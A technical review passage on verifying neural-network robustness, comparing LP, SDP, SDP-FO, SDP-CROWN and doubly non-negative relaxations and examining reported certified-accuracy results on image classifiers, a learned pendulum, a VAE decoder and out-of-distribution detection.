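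For one neuron, he determines exactly when the relaxation is tight. The SDP replaces numbers with vectors, and the acceptable inputs then lie on one side of a hyperbola. The relaxation is tight if the acceptable point nearest to $\hat x$ lies on the hyperbola's axis. For example, with $\hat x=-1$, $\hat z=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the ReLU must return at least 0.2, so the input has to move by at least 1.2. But the nearest point of the hyperbola is off the axis and only 1.04 away, so the relaxation is loose. For the same $\hat x$ and $\hat z$, it is loose for $\rho$ from 0.5 up to 1 and tight for all other positive values.

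With one hidden layer, the SDP is tight if the target's entries are all positive, $\rho$ is small compared with the smallest of them, and the neurons' inputs at $\hat x$ are not too far from the target. With several hidden layers, Zhang finds that it is usually loose, though it remains tight in the trivial case where the unchanged input already meets the target.

These results apply only partly to certification. An input is misclassified when the network's output crosses a flat boundary, which corresponds to a target ball of infinite radius. When the SDP is tight for a finite radius, its solution is a real attack and gives an upper limit on the network's robustness, but a certificate needs a lower limit. Zhang reports that the SDP is often loose in practice for the flat boundary.

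Depth can loosen the SDP relaxation, as a small example shows. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x/2$ is 0.5, and the SDP bound equals it. Passing the ReLU's output through a second ReLU doesn't change the function, since the output is never negative, but it raises the SDP bound to at least 0.60, even with lower and upper limits of 0 and 1 on both neurons.

The increase occurs because each layer passes on a vector that is longer than its value, and the next layer can turn some of the extra length into value. The SDP allows $\vec x$ to be a unit vector orthogonal to $\vec e$, so its value is zero. The first ReLU can then return a vector with value 0.5 and length 0.71, and the next can return one whose value is half the sum of those two numbers, 0.60.

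### Does the SDP always beat the LP?

The chain also shows that the basic SDP is not always at least as tight as the linear program. In the triangle relaxation, the first ReLU returns at most $\tfrac12(x+1)$ and the second is always on, so the LP gives the exact answer, 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the SDP as tighter when there are several ReLUs. This holds for the two-ReLU network but not for the chain, which also has two ReLUs.

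Adding the triangle's upper edge to the SDP makes its bound at least as tight as the LP's, provided both use the same intermediate bounds, because every matrix that the strengthened SDP allows also satisfies the LP's constraints. The 2019 DeepMind paper includes this constraint in its extended relaxation. Even with the diagonal-dominance simplification, that relaxation's best bound is no looser than the LP's, because setting the multipliers of the quadratic constraints to zero leaves the dual of the LP.

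### The convex relaxation barrier

Before 2019, many groups had published verifiers that looked different but relaxed each activation separately. Salman and colleagues put these verifiers in one framework and showed that all of them share a limit, which they named the convex relaxation barrier.

For one neuron with fixed limits on its input, any sound convex relaxation must contain the convex hull of the activation's graph. A method that relaxes each neuron separately therefore cannot give a tighter bound than using the hulls themselves. For a ReLU the hull is the triangle, so no such method can be tighter than the LP with the same intermediate bounds.

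This limit applies to the 2018 dual, Wong and Kolter's method, and two fast verifiers that pass linear bounds through the network, CROWN and DeepPoly. The SDP is outside the framework because it constrains products of different neurons.

### One neuron, all its inputs

The triangle relaxation depends only on the weighted sum that enters the ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past the barrier by taking the convex hull of the neuron's output and all the separate inputs to that sum, each with its own limits. It still relaxes one neuron at a time.

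Suppose all the weights are positive. (For a negative weight, swap the input's limits.) Choose a set $I$ of inputs and let $\ell(I)$ be the value that enters the ReLU when the inputs in $I$ are at their lower limits $l_i$ and all others are at their upper limits $u_i$. Choose $I$ so that $\ell(I)\ge0$ but moving one more input $h$ to its lower limit makes the value negative. Then the output $y$ satisfies

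$$y\le\sum_{i\in I}w_i(x_i-l_i)+\frac{\ell(I)}{u_h-l_h}(x_h-l_h).$$

If the ReLU can switch, these inequalities, along with $y\ge0$, $y\ge w^\top x+b$ and the limits on the inputs, describe the hull exactly.

In the two-ReLU network, the constraints include $y_1\le1+x_2$ for the first ReLU and $y_2\le1-x_2$ for the second. Adding these two gives an upper bound of 2 on $y_1+y_2$, which equals the true maximum. The LP gives a bound of 3 and the SDP gives 2.41.

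For a single neuron, the joint hull's advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Consider a ReLU that adds up 100 inputs between $-1$ and 1. If half the inputs are 1 and half are $-1$, the sum and the output are both 0. The triangle allows an output of 50, because the sum could range from $-100$ to 100. The joint hull allows only 0, because it is exact at every corner of the input box.

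The number of inequalities can grow exponentially, to as many as 1,260 for ten inputs and about 1.8 million for twenty. A verifier can add only the ones it needs, because an algorithm by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues finds the inequality that a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The team used this idea to build a linear programming verifier and a faster one that passes bounds through the network. On a public set of benchmark networks, the faster one verified more than the best possible method based on triangles.

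The relaxation still loses information in deeper networks. A later neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, and the hull is taken over a box that can include combinations of values the network never produces.

### The gap on a trained network

The barrier theorem ranks relaxations but does not give the gap between the best of them and the exact optimum. The exactness conditions depend on the image as well as the network, and the gap may still be zero when a sufficient condition fails. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap on each trained network.

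Salman and colleagues measured it for the LP. They solved a linear program for every hidden neuron's limits and then for the specification, which gives the tightest result that separate relaxations allow. For comparison they ran a projected gradient attack, Wong and Kolter's one-pass bound and an exact mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour. Where the exact solver ran out of time, it left a range for the true error. The table gives error rates under attack on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

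| Training | $\epsilon$ | Found by attack | Exact solver | Best LP bound | One-pass bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with attacks alone because it uses an exact solver. For the adversarially trained network at $\epsilon=0.1$, the true error is at most 34.37%, while the LP gives a bound of 61.59%, so the relaxation adds at least 27 percentage points. For the network trained to minimize Wong and Kolter's bound, the LP overstates the error by less than 3 points.

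The team also estimated the largest perturbation that each network withstands, using only ten images per dataset because the estimates took so much computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius that the linear programs certified was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller.

The 2019 exactness paper reports results for PGD-SDP on three MNIST networks from Raghunathan and colleagues, with $\epsilon=0.1$. Each verifier's figure is the share of images that it could not prove correct:

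| Training | Found by attack | LP | PGD-SDP | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bound on the gradient | 14.43% | 97% | 16.32% | 18% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 18.73% | 22% | 18.97% | 20% |
| adversarial examples | 9% | 78% | 67% | 20% |

The full SDP's figures come from a random 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. PGD-SDP came within two points of the attack on the first two networks, but the gap on the third was 58 points. The full SDP proved about 80% of its sample correct on that network, so a weak attack can't be the main cause. Most of the gap must come from the diagonal-dominance simplification or from optimization that stopped too early. The simplification also cut the time per image to about 130 seconds, compared with 8,100 for the full SDP.

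On CIFAR-10 networks with 47,000 hidden units and perturbations of 2/255, Dvijotham and colleagues had no full SDP results for comparison. PGD-SDP reduced the share of unproved images by 5.5 to 5.9 percentage points relative to the LP, in one case from 91.1% to 85.4%. The attack succeeded on 43.2% of the images for that network, so the true error lies between 43.2% and 85.4%. Without an exact solver or a tighter relaxation, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a weak attack.

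## Experiments on image classifiers not trained to be verifiable

When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers can only bound its true robust accuracy, with verified accuracy as the lower bound and accuracy under attack as the upper bound. The gap between them is the share of images that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to prove robust.

The share of images left undecided depends on the network as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier's bound is always 0.6 above the true maximum. It will leave few images undecided on a network whose true maxima are mostly below $-1$, but many on one whose maxima cluster just below zero. A wider gap in percentage points therefore doesn't always mean looser bounds.

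### The 2018 study

Dvijotham and colleagues compared their dual with another verifier on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. They chose these activations because, for ReLU networks, the dual's best bound equals that of the known LP relaxation. They allowed 300 seconds for each wrong label on each image, or up to 45 minutes per image. The attack used L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients.

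For changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, the verified error rates nearly matched those the attack found. Raghunathan and colleagues' competing semidefinite bound, for networks with one hidden layer, gave a useful result only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. Training networks to minimize a verifier's own bound allowed stronger results for larger changes. Other groups had proved robustness to changes of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, for networks trained this way.

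The team also applied the dual to adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It believed its CIFAR-10 bounds were the first nontrivial ones for that dataset, but described the model's quality as "rather poor".

### SDP-FO on 500 images

The 2020 experiments with SDP-FO used larger and more accurate networks. The fully connected networks (MLP) had about 1,000 activations. Of the convolutional networks, CNN-A had about 10,000 activations and 200,000 parameters, and CNN-B had 20,000 activations and 2 million parameters. Dathathri and colleagues used projected gradient attacks. They ran the solver on a single P100 GPU for at most about 15 minutes per fully connected instance and 3 hours per convolutional one.

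For each dataset, all percentages in the table are of the same 500 test images. Each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on MNIST (0.05 for the network with ordinary training) and up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. "Mixed" training averages the loss on ordinary and adversarial images, and "wide" means the training perturbations were up to 4.4/255 instead of 2.2/255.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy | SDP-FO | LP |
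|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | semidefinite bound | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, MLP | Wong and Kolter's bound | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| MNIST, MLP | adversarial | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, MLP | ordinary | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, CNN-A | adversarial | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | mixed | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | mixed, wide | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
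| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | adversarial | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | adversarial, wide | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

On the convolutional MNIST network, SDP-FO proved 439 of the 500 images robust and the LP relaxation proved 2. SDP-FO and the attack together left only 37 images undecided, so neither can have been very weak on this network.

The advantage disappears on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, which comes from the same triangle relaxation as the LP. The two relaxations differ by only four images on that network. On the network trained with a semidefinite bound, the LP does much worse than SDP-FO, so training a network for one verifier does not make it easy to verify with every method.

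A "verification-agnostic" network is not trained on a verifier's bound, but it may be trained for robustness. Only one network in the table, a small one, was trained on ordinary images alone, and SDP-FO left 18.6% of images undecided for that network even at half the usual radius. The paper includes no convolutional image classifier trained without adversarial examples, so its results for convolutional classifiers apply only to those with some adversarial training.

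The choice of adversarial training also affects how much a verifier can prove. Training CNN-B on wider perturbations raised its verified accuracy from 32.8% to 46.0% but reduced its ordinary accuracy from 80.3% to 72.0%. The gap between the relaxations nearly disappeared for a version of CNN-A trained only on wide adversarial perturbations, with a verified accuracy of 40.0% using SDP-FO and 38.9% using the LP. That network's ordinary accuracy was only 56.4%.

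Larger radii were harder. When Dathathri and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 on MNIST, with a network trained for that radius, 80.0% of images survived the attack and SDP-FO proved 43.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures for an adversarially trained CNN-A were 30.6% and 18.0%, compared with 3.8% for the LP. (The paper attributes the SDP-FO figures in this paragraph, and the 40.0% for CNN-A with wide adversarial training, to 100 test images. But 43.4% cannot be a share of 100, so at least one figure comes from another sample.)

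### What the comparisons with other solvers measure

SDP-FO's solver made larger networks feasible, but on the small adversarially trained MLP in the table, its improvement over earlier semidefinite results came almost entirely from better intermediate bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues had proved 82% of images robust with an interior-point solver. SDP-FO proved 83.0% robust with intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, and 91.2% with bounds from CROWN, the fast method that passes linear bounds through the network.

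On another adversarially trained network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, SDP-FO verified 79.2% of images, and 84.0% survived the attack. For comparison, Dathathri and colleagues list a verified accuracy of 34.4% for an exact mixed-integer solver, which they take from Salman and colleagues. But Salman and colleagues reported 34.37% as the upper limit on this network's error rate, so the correct figure is probably 65.6%. SDP-FO still verified more images, and the solver had a time limit of one hour.

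### Why the gap widens with size

Loose bounds, rather than memory, are the obstacle to running SDP-FO on much larger networks, since its memory use grows only linearly. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap between SDP-FO and the attack is larger for CNN-B than for CNN-A, and that it grew further with network size in preliminary experiments.

The fairest comparison is between versions trained the same way. With adversarial training at 2.2/255, the gap was 14.2 percentage points for CNN-A and 31.2 for CNN-B. Both networks have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so depth can't explain the difference, but CNN-B has twice as many activations and ten times as many parameters.

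In the comparison with MOSEK, most of the gap came from the relaxation. But that test covered only ten images and one small fully connected network, so it is weak evidence about a network with 20,000 activations.

The optimizer may be part of the problem on larger networks. Repairing a negative eigenvalue adds more to the bound when there are more activations, so if the search stops at an eigenvalue of $-0.0001$, the repair adds 0.5 for CNN-A and 1.0 for CNN-B. CNN-B also has about twice as many multipliers to optimize within the same limit of 150,000 steps. But the intermediate bounds may also be looser in the wider network, and the attack may be further from the true worst case. Separating these causes would require solving the same relaxation of a convolutional network to near-optimality by another method, and the 2020 paper reports no such result.

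### Splitting the matrix by layer

Later work still used general-purpose solvers, but on smaller problems. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) split the large semidefinite matrix into one matrix per pair of adjacent layers and added the upper edge of the triangle relaxation as a constraint. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) added constraints obtained by multiplying pairs of valid inequalities. Boyer and colleagues reran both methods alongside their own, which handles all wrong labels in one SDP.

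Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that are always on. Each is a linear function of the layer below, so they replace it with that function and drop its row from the matrix. This creates products between non-adjacent layers, which the smaller matrices do not contain. Boyer and colleagues bound each product using the limits on its two factors, which saves time but loosens the relaxation.

They tested two fully connected MNIST networks, 9×100 and 9×200 (layers by neurons per layer), and one fully connected network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. All three had adversarial training. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method proved robust, with the average time per image:

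| Method | 9×100, $\epsilon=0.026$ | 9×200, $\epsilon=0.015$ | CIFAR-100, $\epsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| split by layer | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 72,136 s for one image |
| split, with 10% of the product constraints | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 92,776 s for one image |
| one SDP for all labels | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) |

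The original SDP, with one large matrix, took 48,817 seconds per image on 9×200, so splitting by layer made it about 50 times faster. The extra product constraints of the second method certified no additional images on either MNIST network. Combining the labels helped on 9×200, where Boyer and colleagues could include 60% of the product constraints, but on 9×100 their method was slower and certified fewer images than the simplest method. They attribute the lower certification rate to the removal of neurons.

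Combining labels saves the most time when there are many of them, but the CIFAR-100 test is weak evidence of useful robustness. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the permitted set contains no other image with 256 levels. The comparison also lacks attack accuracies, so we cannot tell how many of the unproved images were robust.

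### Low-rank solvers and SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues tested other semidefinite methods on inputs in a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$. They used the first 200 test images of each dataset and one V100 GPU. Their baseline takes the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together. The product is an upper bound on how fast the output can change, because a ReLU never increases distances.

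The results, with average times per image for SDP-CROWN, were:

| Network | $\rho$ | Attack accuracy | Baseline | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 54% | 29% | 1.5% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 77% | 0% | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 39% | 7.5% | 49% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% | 0% | 49.5% (16 s) |
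| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

α-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network and optimizes their slopes. It does poorly here because it builds those bounds for the smallest box around the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the corners of that box are 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN constructs its bounds for the ball directly.

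The full semidefinite relaxation was even tighter on the MLP, the only network where Chiu and colleagues could solve it. Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver proved 53% of images robust, when attacks showed that at most 54% could be, and took 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN proved 32.5%, so it lost much of the full relaxation's tightness on this network, but it could also run on networks that the low-rank solver could not handle.

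These figures are not comparable with SDP-FO's, even for networks with the same names, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to limit how fast its output can change. The retrained networks were therefore not verification-agnostic. On the MNIST ConvLarge network, the baseline proved 77%, and SDP-CROWN added only 2.5 percentage points.

The sets of permitted inputs also differ, and a certificate for either set does not imply one for the other. The SDP-FO experiments allow every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2/255, which moves the image a distance of about 111/255, well outside a ball of radius 24/255. The ball allows a single pixel value to change by 24/255, which SDP-FO's box does not.

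### Requiring non-negative products

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter relaxation. It describes a ReLU by its output $y$ and the amount by which the output exceeds the input, $n=y-z$. Both are non-negative, and their product is zero. The distances of the inputs from their limits are also non-negative, so the product of any two of these quantities must be non-negative, a constraint that the ordinary SDP does not enforce.

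The two-ReLU network shows what the new condition excludes. The SDP reached its bound of 2.41 by averaging two cases, with $x_1=1$ in both and $x_2$ equal to 1 or $-1$. For the first ReLU, the excess $n_1$ was $-0.29$ in the first case and $0.71$ in the second. Multiplying by $1+x_2$ gives $-0.59$ and 0, which average to $-0.29$. Neither $n_1$ nor $1+x_2$ can be negative in the real network, so the new condition rules this solution out. In fact, if we fix $x_1=1$, the condition $n_1y_1=0$ gives

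$$n_1^2=n_1(y_1-z_1)=-n_1(1+x_2).$$

The right-hand side cannot be positive, so $n_1=0$ and the first ReLU's output is correct. The same argument applies to the second ReLU, and the bound for $x_1=1$ is exactly 2.

This "doubly non-negative" relaxation weakens an exact formulation by Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022). The exact version requires the matrix of products to be a sum of matrices $vv^\top$, where each vector $v$ has no negative entries. Even checking whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

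Zhang and colleagues use a low-rank search to solve the SDP relaxation. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, its result matched an exact solver's in 95% of cases. But the search can stop at a local optimum, which does not prove a bound. Proving optimality requires multipliers that meet a further condition, and finding them currently requires solving an SDP as large as the original. The speed tests used a toy network with a single permitted input. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

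### Tightness against network size

The table lists the main relaxations used without case splitting, roughly from loosest to tightest. The order is approximate because the basic SDP can be looser than the LP, and SDP-CROWN's advantage applies to ball-shaped input sets. The times come from different hardware and networks, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Reported time | Largest network in the tests |
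|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | loosest; treats neurons as independent | about one pass through the network | 46,912 hidden units |
| Triangles (LP), nonconvex solver | the best possible with a separate relaxation for each activation | 0.175 s per bound | 46,912 hidden units |
| ZonoDual | can be tighter than the LP; keeps some dependencies within a layer | 19–38 s per image | fully connected 8×200 and a small convolutional network |
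| PGD-SDP | at least as tight as the LP at its optimum | about 130 s per image on MNIST | 47,000 hidden units |
| SDP-CROWN | much tighter than α-CROWN on balls, but looser than the full SDP on the one network with both | 73 s per image | 65,000 neurons |
| Full SDP, SDP-FO | often much tighter than the LP; the gap to attacks grows with size | up to 3 hours per instance | 20,000 activations |
| Full SDP, low-rank solver | within one percentage point of the attack on one network | 0.3 hours per image | one fully connected MNIST network |
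| Doubly non-negative SDP | at least as tight as the full SDP; often exact on tiny networks | proof of optimality needs a full-size SDP | small random networks |

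## Experiments on physical, semantic and probabilistic specifications

Qin and colleagues measured tightness by the share of test points that the verifier and an attack together left undecided, which is also how researchers measure it for image classifiers. The attack was a gradient search with 20 random restarts. They applied both to a small box around each test point because the set of all reasonable inputs, such as all images that count as handwritten digits, is hard to define.

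### Energy in a learned pendulum

Qin and colleagues trained small networks to predict the state of a damped half-metre pendulum 0.1 seconds ahead. They used the MuJoCo physics simulator to generate 90,000 pairs of successive states and held back 27,000 for testing. Each network's three inputs are the cosine of the angle, the sine of the angle and a tenth of the angular velocity. Its 120 parameters are consistent with one hidden layer of 20 neurons without biases. Within a box of radius 0.01 around an input, each position coordinate can change by up to 5 millimetres and the angular velocity by up to 0.1 radians per second.

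The network has only three inputs, so brute force is feasible, and the team searched a grid of about 239,000 points for predictions that gain energy. At radius 0.02, the search found no gain around 73.98% of the test points, and the convex relaxation proved the specification for 70.00%. The gap between these percentages grew from 3.98 points at radius 0.02 to 22.05 points at radius 0.06. The relaxation ran about ten times faster than the grid search.

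The grid search proves nothing about the points between grid points, although the paper describes it as exhaustive verification. A proof would need a limit $K$ on how much the specification function $F$ can change per unit of distance. If every point of the box lies within $r$ of a grid point, then $F\le-Kr$ on the grid implies $F\le0$ throughout the box. The paper reports no such limit. Any violation found on the grid is still real, so 73.98% is an upper limit on the true share that satisfies the specification, and at radius 0.02 the relaxation missed at most 3.98 percentage points.

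The boxes also contain states that no rigid pendulum can reach. The cosine and sine vary independently within a box, so almost every point in it describes a pendulum slightly longer or shorter than half a metre. The training data contained no such states, and some of the violations may occur only in those states.

The team then compared two models to see whether verification gives useful information about quality:

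| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | prediction error plus two energy penalties | prediction error only |
| One-step error on test data | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Test points verified at radius 0.06 | 64.16% | 34.53% |
| Prediction over 200 steps | follows the simulator closely and comes to rest | keeps oscillating |

Model B beats model A by a quarter on the usual test, average error on held-out data, but does worse over 20 seconds of simulated time. This is a good example of a defect that test error misses, but one pair of models and one plotted trajectory are too little evidence to establish that verifiability predicts quality. Model A's training also directly penalized predicted energy gains, which could explain both its higher verified share and its better long-run behaviour. Counting energy gains in ordinary predictions might have distinguished the models without any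 proof, but the paper does not include that comparison.

The 64.16% also conflicts with the tightness results, which come from model A too. The specification cannot be easier to satisfy over a larger box, so the grid's share at radius 0.06 is at most 73.98%. Subtracting the gap of 22.05 points leaves at most 51.93% verified. Either one of the figures is wrong, or they come from different test points.

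### Label distances and digit sums

The semantic specification limits the expected distance between the predicted label and the true one to 0.23. Qin and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For pixel changes of up to 6/255, fewer than 0.9% of the test images remained undecided. They also compared two such networks, verifying 93.5% of images for one and 84.3% for the other. As a qualitative illustration, they plotted the labels each network assigns to points on a plane through three vehicle images, and the network with the higher verified share kept more consistently to vehicle labels.

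High verified shares are easier to reach on this specification than they appear. A classifier that ignored the image and gave all ten labels equal probability would always satisfy it. Its expected distance is largest for aeroplanes, at 0.225, still below the limit. The specification rules out confident mistakes between distant labels, so a certificate for it is weak evidence that the classifier recognises images well.

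For digit sums, the team used a network with 15,880 parameters and required the expected error of the sum of two digits to be at most 1. The main text reports that under 1.5% of cases were undecided at 2/255 and about 13% at 6/255. The appendix, which uses the same network, gives larger gaps for two digits and adds results for three and four:

| Digits added | Undecided at 2/255 | Undecided at 6/255 |
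|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 51.8% |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy for two digits. In either version, the bound loosens quickly, probably because the specification involves products of probabilities. With four digits, only 53.3% of cases meet the specification even on unperturbed images, so a gap of 51.8 points at 6/255 means the method proved at most 1.5% of cases.

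A fourth specification required an MNIST classifier never to become completely certain. Verification left 19.9% of images undecided at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and about 44% at 6/255. The printed formula is missing a factor, so if the team's code followed it, these figures apply to a different property.

The CIFAR-10 and digit-sum networks used certified training, which minimizes a verifier's bound to make the finished network easy to verify. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained by standard or adversarial methods are usually hard to verify, even when they seem robust. The 0.9% result shows that relaxing the semantic specification adds little looseness when the relaxation of the network is already tight. The size of the gap for an ordinary classifier cannot be inferred from this result.

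### Two earlier tasks

In 2018 Dvijotham and colleagues found a way to verify some nonlinear specifications with a verifier for linear ones. They trained networks on the histories of 10,000 GitHub repositories to predict whether a repository would pass 40 commits within 250 days. The network makes a new prediction with each day's data, and a useful network should not keep changing its prediction. The specification limits how many times the prediction can change when an attacker can alter every input feature by up to 3% at each step.

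For each day, the dual bound excludes answers that the attacker cannot produce, and the rest stay on that day's list. A dynamic program then finds the sequence of listed answers with the most changes. For each answer on today's list, it takes the counts for yesterday's answers, adds one wherever the answer differs, and keeps the highest total. If the lists for three days are {yes, no}, {yes, no} and {no}, the sequence with the most changes is no, yes, no, with two. A loose dual bound can only lengthen the lists, so the result is still a valid upper limit on the number of changes.

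The team averaged the results over 100 unseen repositories and published them as a graph. The predictions were easy to change in the first days, when the network had little information.

Dvijotham and colleagues' digit-sum task also uses the classifier's output labels, whereas the 2019 version uses its probabilities. Working with labels avoids products of probabilities. An attacker divides a perturbation budget between two images and tries to move the predicted sum as far as possible from the true one. Dvijotham and colleagues describe their bounds as tight, but their evidence comes from a single random pair of MNIST digits and one adversarially trained sigmoid network.

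### The decoder of an image generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild images. The encoder takes an image and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a short random list, the latent code. The decoder turns a code back into an image. Dathathri and colleagues used SDP-FO to check that the decoder's output stays close to the original image when every number in the code can move by up to $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean. They required the squared difference between the two images, summed over pixels, to stay below 40.97.

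This specification is quadratic in the output, so SDP-FO handles it directly, while a linear or mixed-integer program would first have to relax it. The decoder had about 10,000 activations and was not trained to be verifiable. SDP-FO verified half of 100 sampled MNIST images at $\alpha\approx0.5$, while interval bounds verified half only at $\alpha\approx0.01$. Up to $\alpha=0.1$, the share SDP-FO verified nearly matched the share that withstood an attack. Verification took up to 7 hours per image on one GPU.

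The 50-fold improvement is over a weak baseline, because interval arithmetic adds up the worst error of every pixel even though there may be no single code that produces them all. The near-match with the attack is better evidence that the bound is tight, but it covers only the smaller perturbations.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction shows the right digit. The threshold of 40.97 is the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label, so for about half of all digits, some image of a different digit lies within the threshold.

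The range of codes is also narrow. In normal use, a VAE draws each number in the code from a normal distribution, and the number falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time. If the encoder's 16 outputs are eight means and eight standard deviations, eight independent numbers would all fall in that range only about 0.05% of the time. Berrada and colleagues propose limiting the average reconstruction error over random codes, a specification that fits normal use better. They can express it with their functional multipliers but report no experiment on it.

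### Detecting unfamiliar images

Berrada and colleagues tested functional multipliers on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising images unlike the training data. Their detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest label probability, averaged over the network's randomness, is low. An attacker may alter the unfamiliar images to raise the classifier's confidence.

The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that ignores the image scores 50%. The team calculated a guaranteed AUC by replacing each unfamiliar image's confidence with a proven upper limit. The AUC under attack instead uses the highest confidence an attack found, so the true worst-case AUC lies between these two values.

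The MNIST classifiers had to detect images from EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers had to detect images from CIFAR-100. The baseline derives its guarantee from the limits on the network's scores alone. Times are medians per image, with the baseline first and the extra time for functional multipliers second:

| Network | Radius | Baseline AUC | With functional multipliers | AUC under attack | Time |
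|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, fully connected | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% | 40 + 39 s |
| Bayesian, fully connected | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% | 40 + 37 s |
| Bayesian, fully connected | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% | 38 + 36 s |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% | 53 + 52 s |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% | 55 + 54 s |
| VGG-16 with dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 51 + 35 s |
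| VGG-64 with dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% | 372 + 49 s |

The bound on VGG-64 improved greatly, from 0% to 29.5%, in little extra time. But a detector that ignored the image would score 50%, so the bound does not prove that the detector is useful against an attacker. Only the Bayesian network received a guarantee above 50%, and only at the two smaller radii.

The attack results for that network are also suspect. A larger radius gives the attacker more options, so the AUC under attack should fall, but it rises from 86.9% to 88.8%. The attack must have missed stronger perturbations at the larger radii, so part of the gap there is due to the weak attack.

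VGG-64 is also smaller than its name and listed neuron count suggest. The 64 is the number of filters in its first layer, and the network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The results table lists 11.8 million neurons, but the architecture in the appendix has about 92,000. For all three VGG networks the team tested, the listed figure is 128 times the number in the architecture, so the count may cover a batch of 128 images. Even with 92,000 neurons, VGG-64 is more than four times the size of the largest image classifier on which Dathathri and colleagues ran SDP-FO.

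The network's randomness comes entirely from dropout on the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons. The permitted change to the input is only about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual pixel scale.

### Robust classification with Bayesian networks

The Bayesian classifiers have randomness in every weight. Berrada and colleagues took MNIST networks that Wicker and colleagues had trained and cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. They then tried to prove that the averaged prediction stays correct on the first 500 test images:

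| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Radius | Baseline | With functional multipliers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

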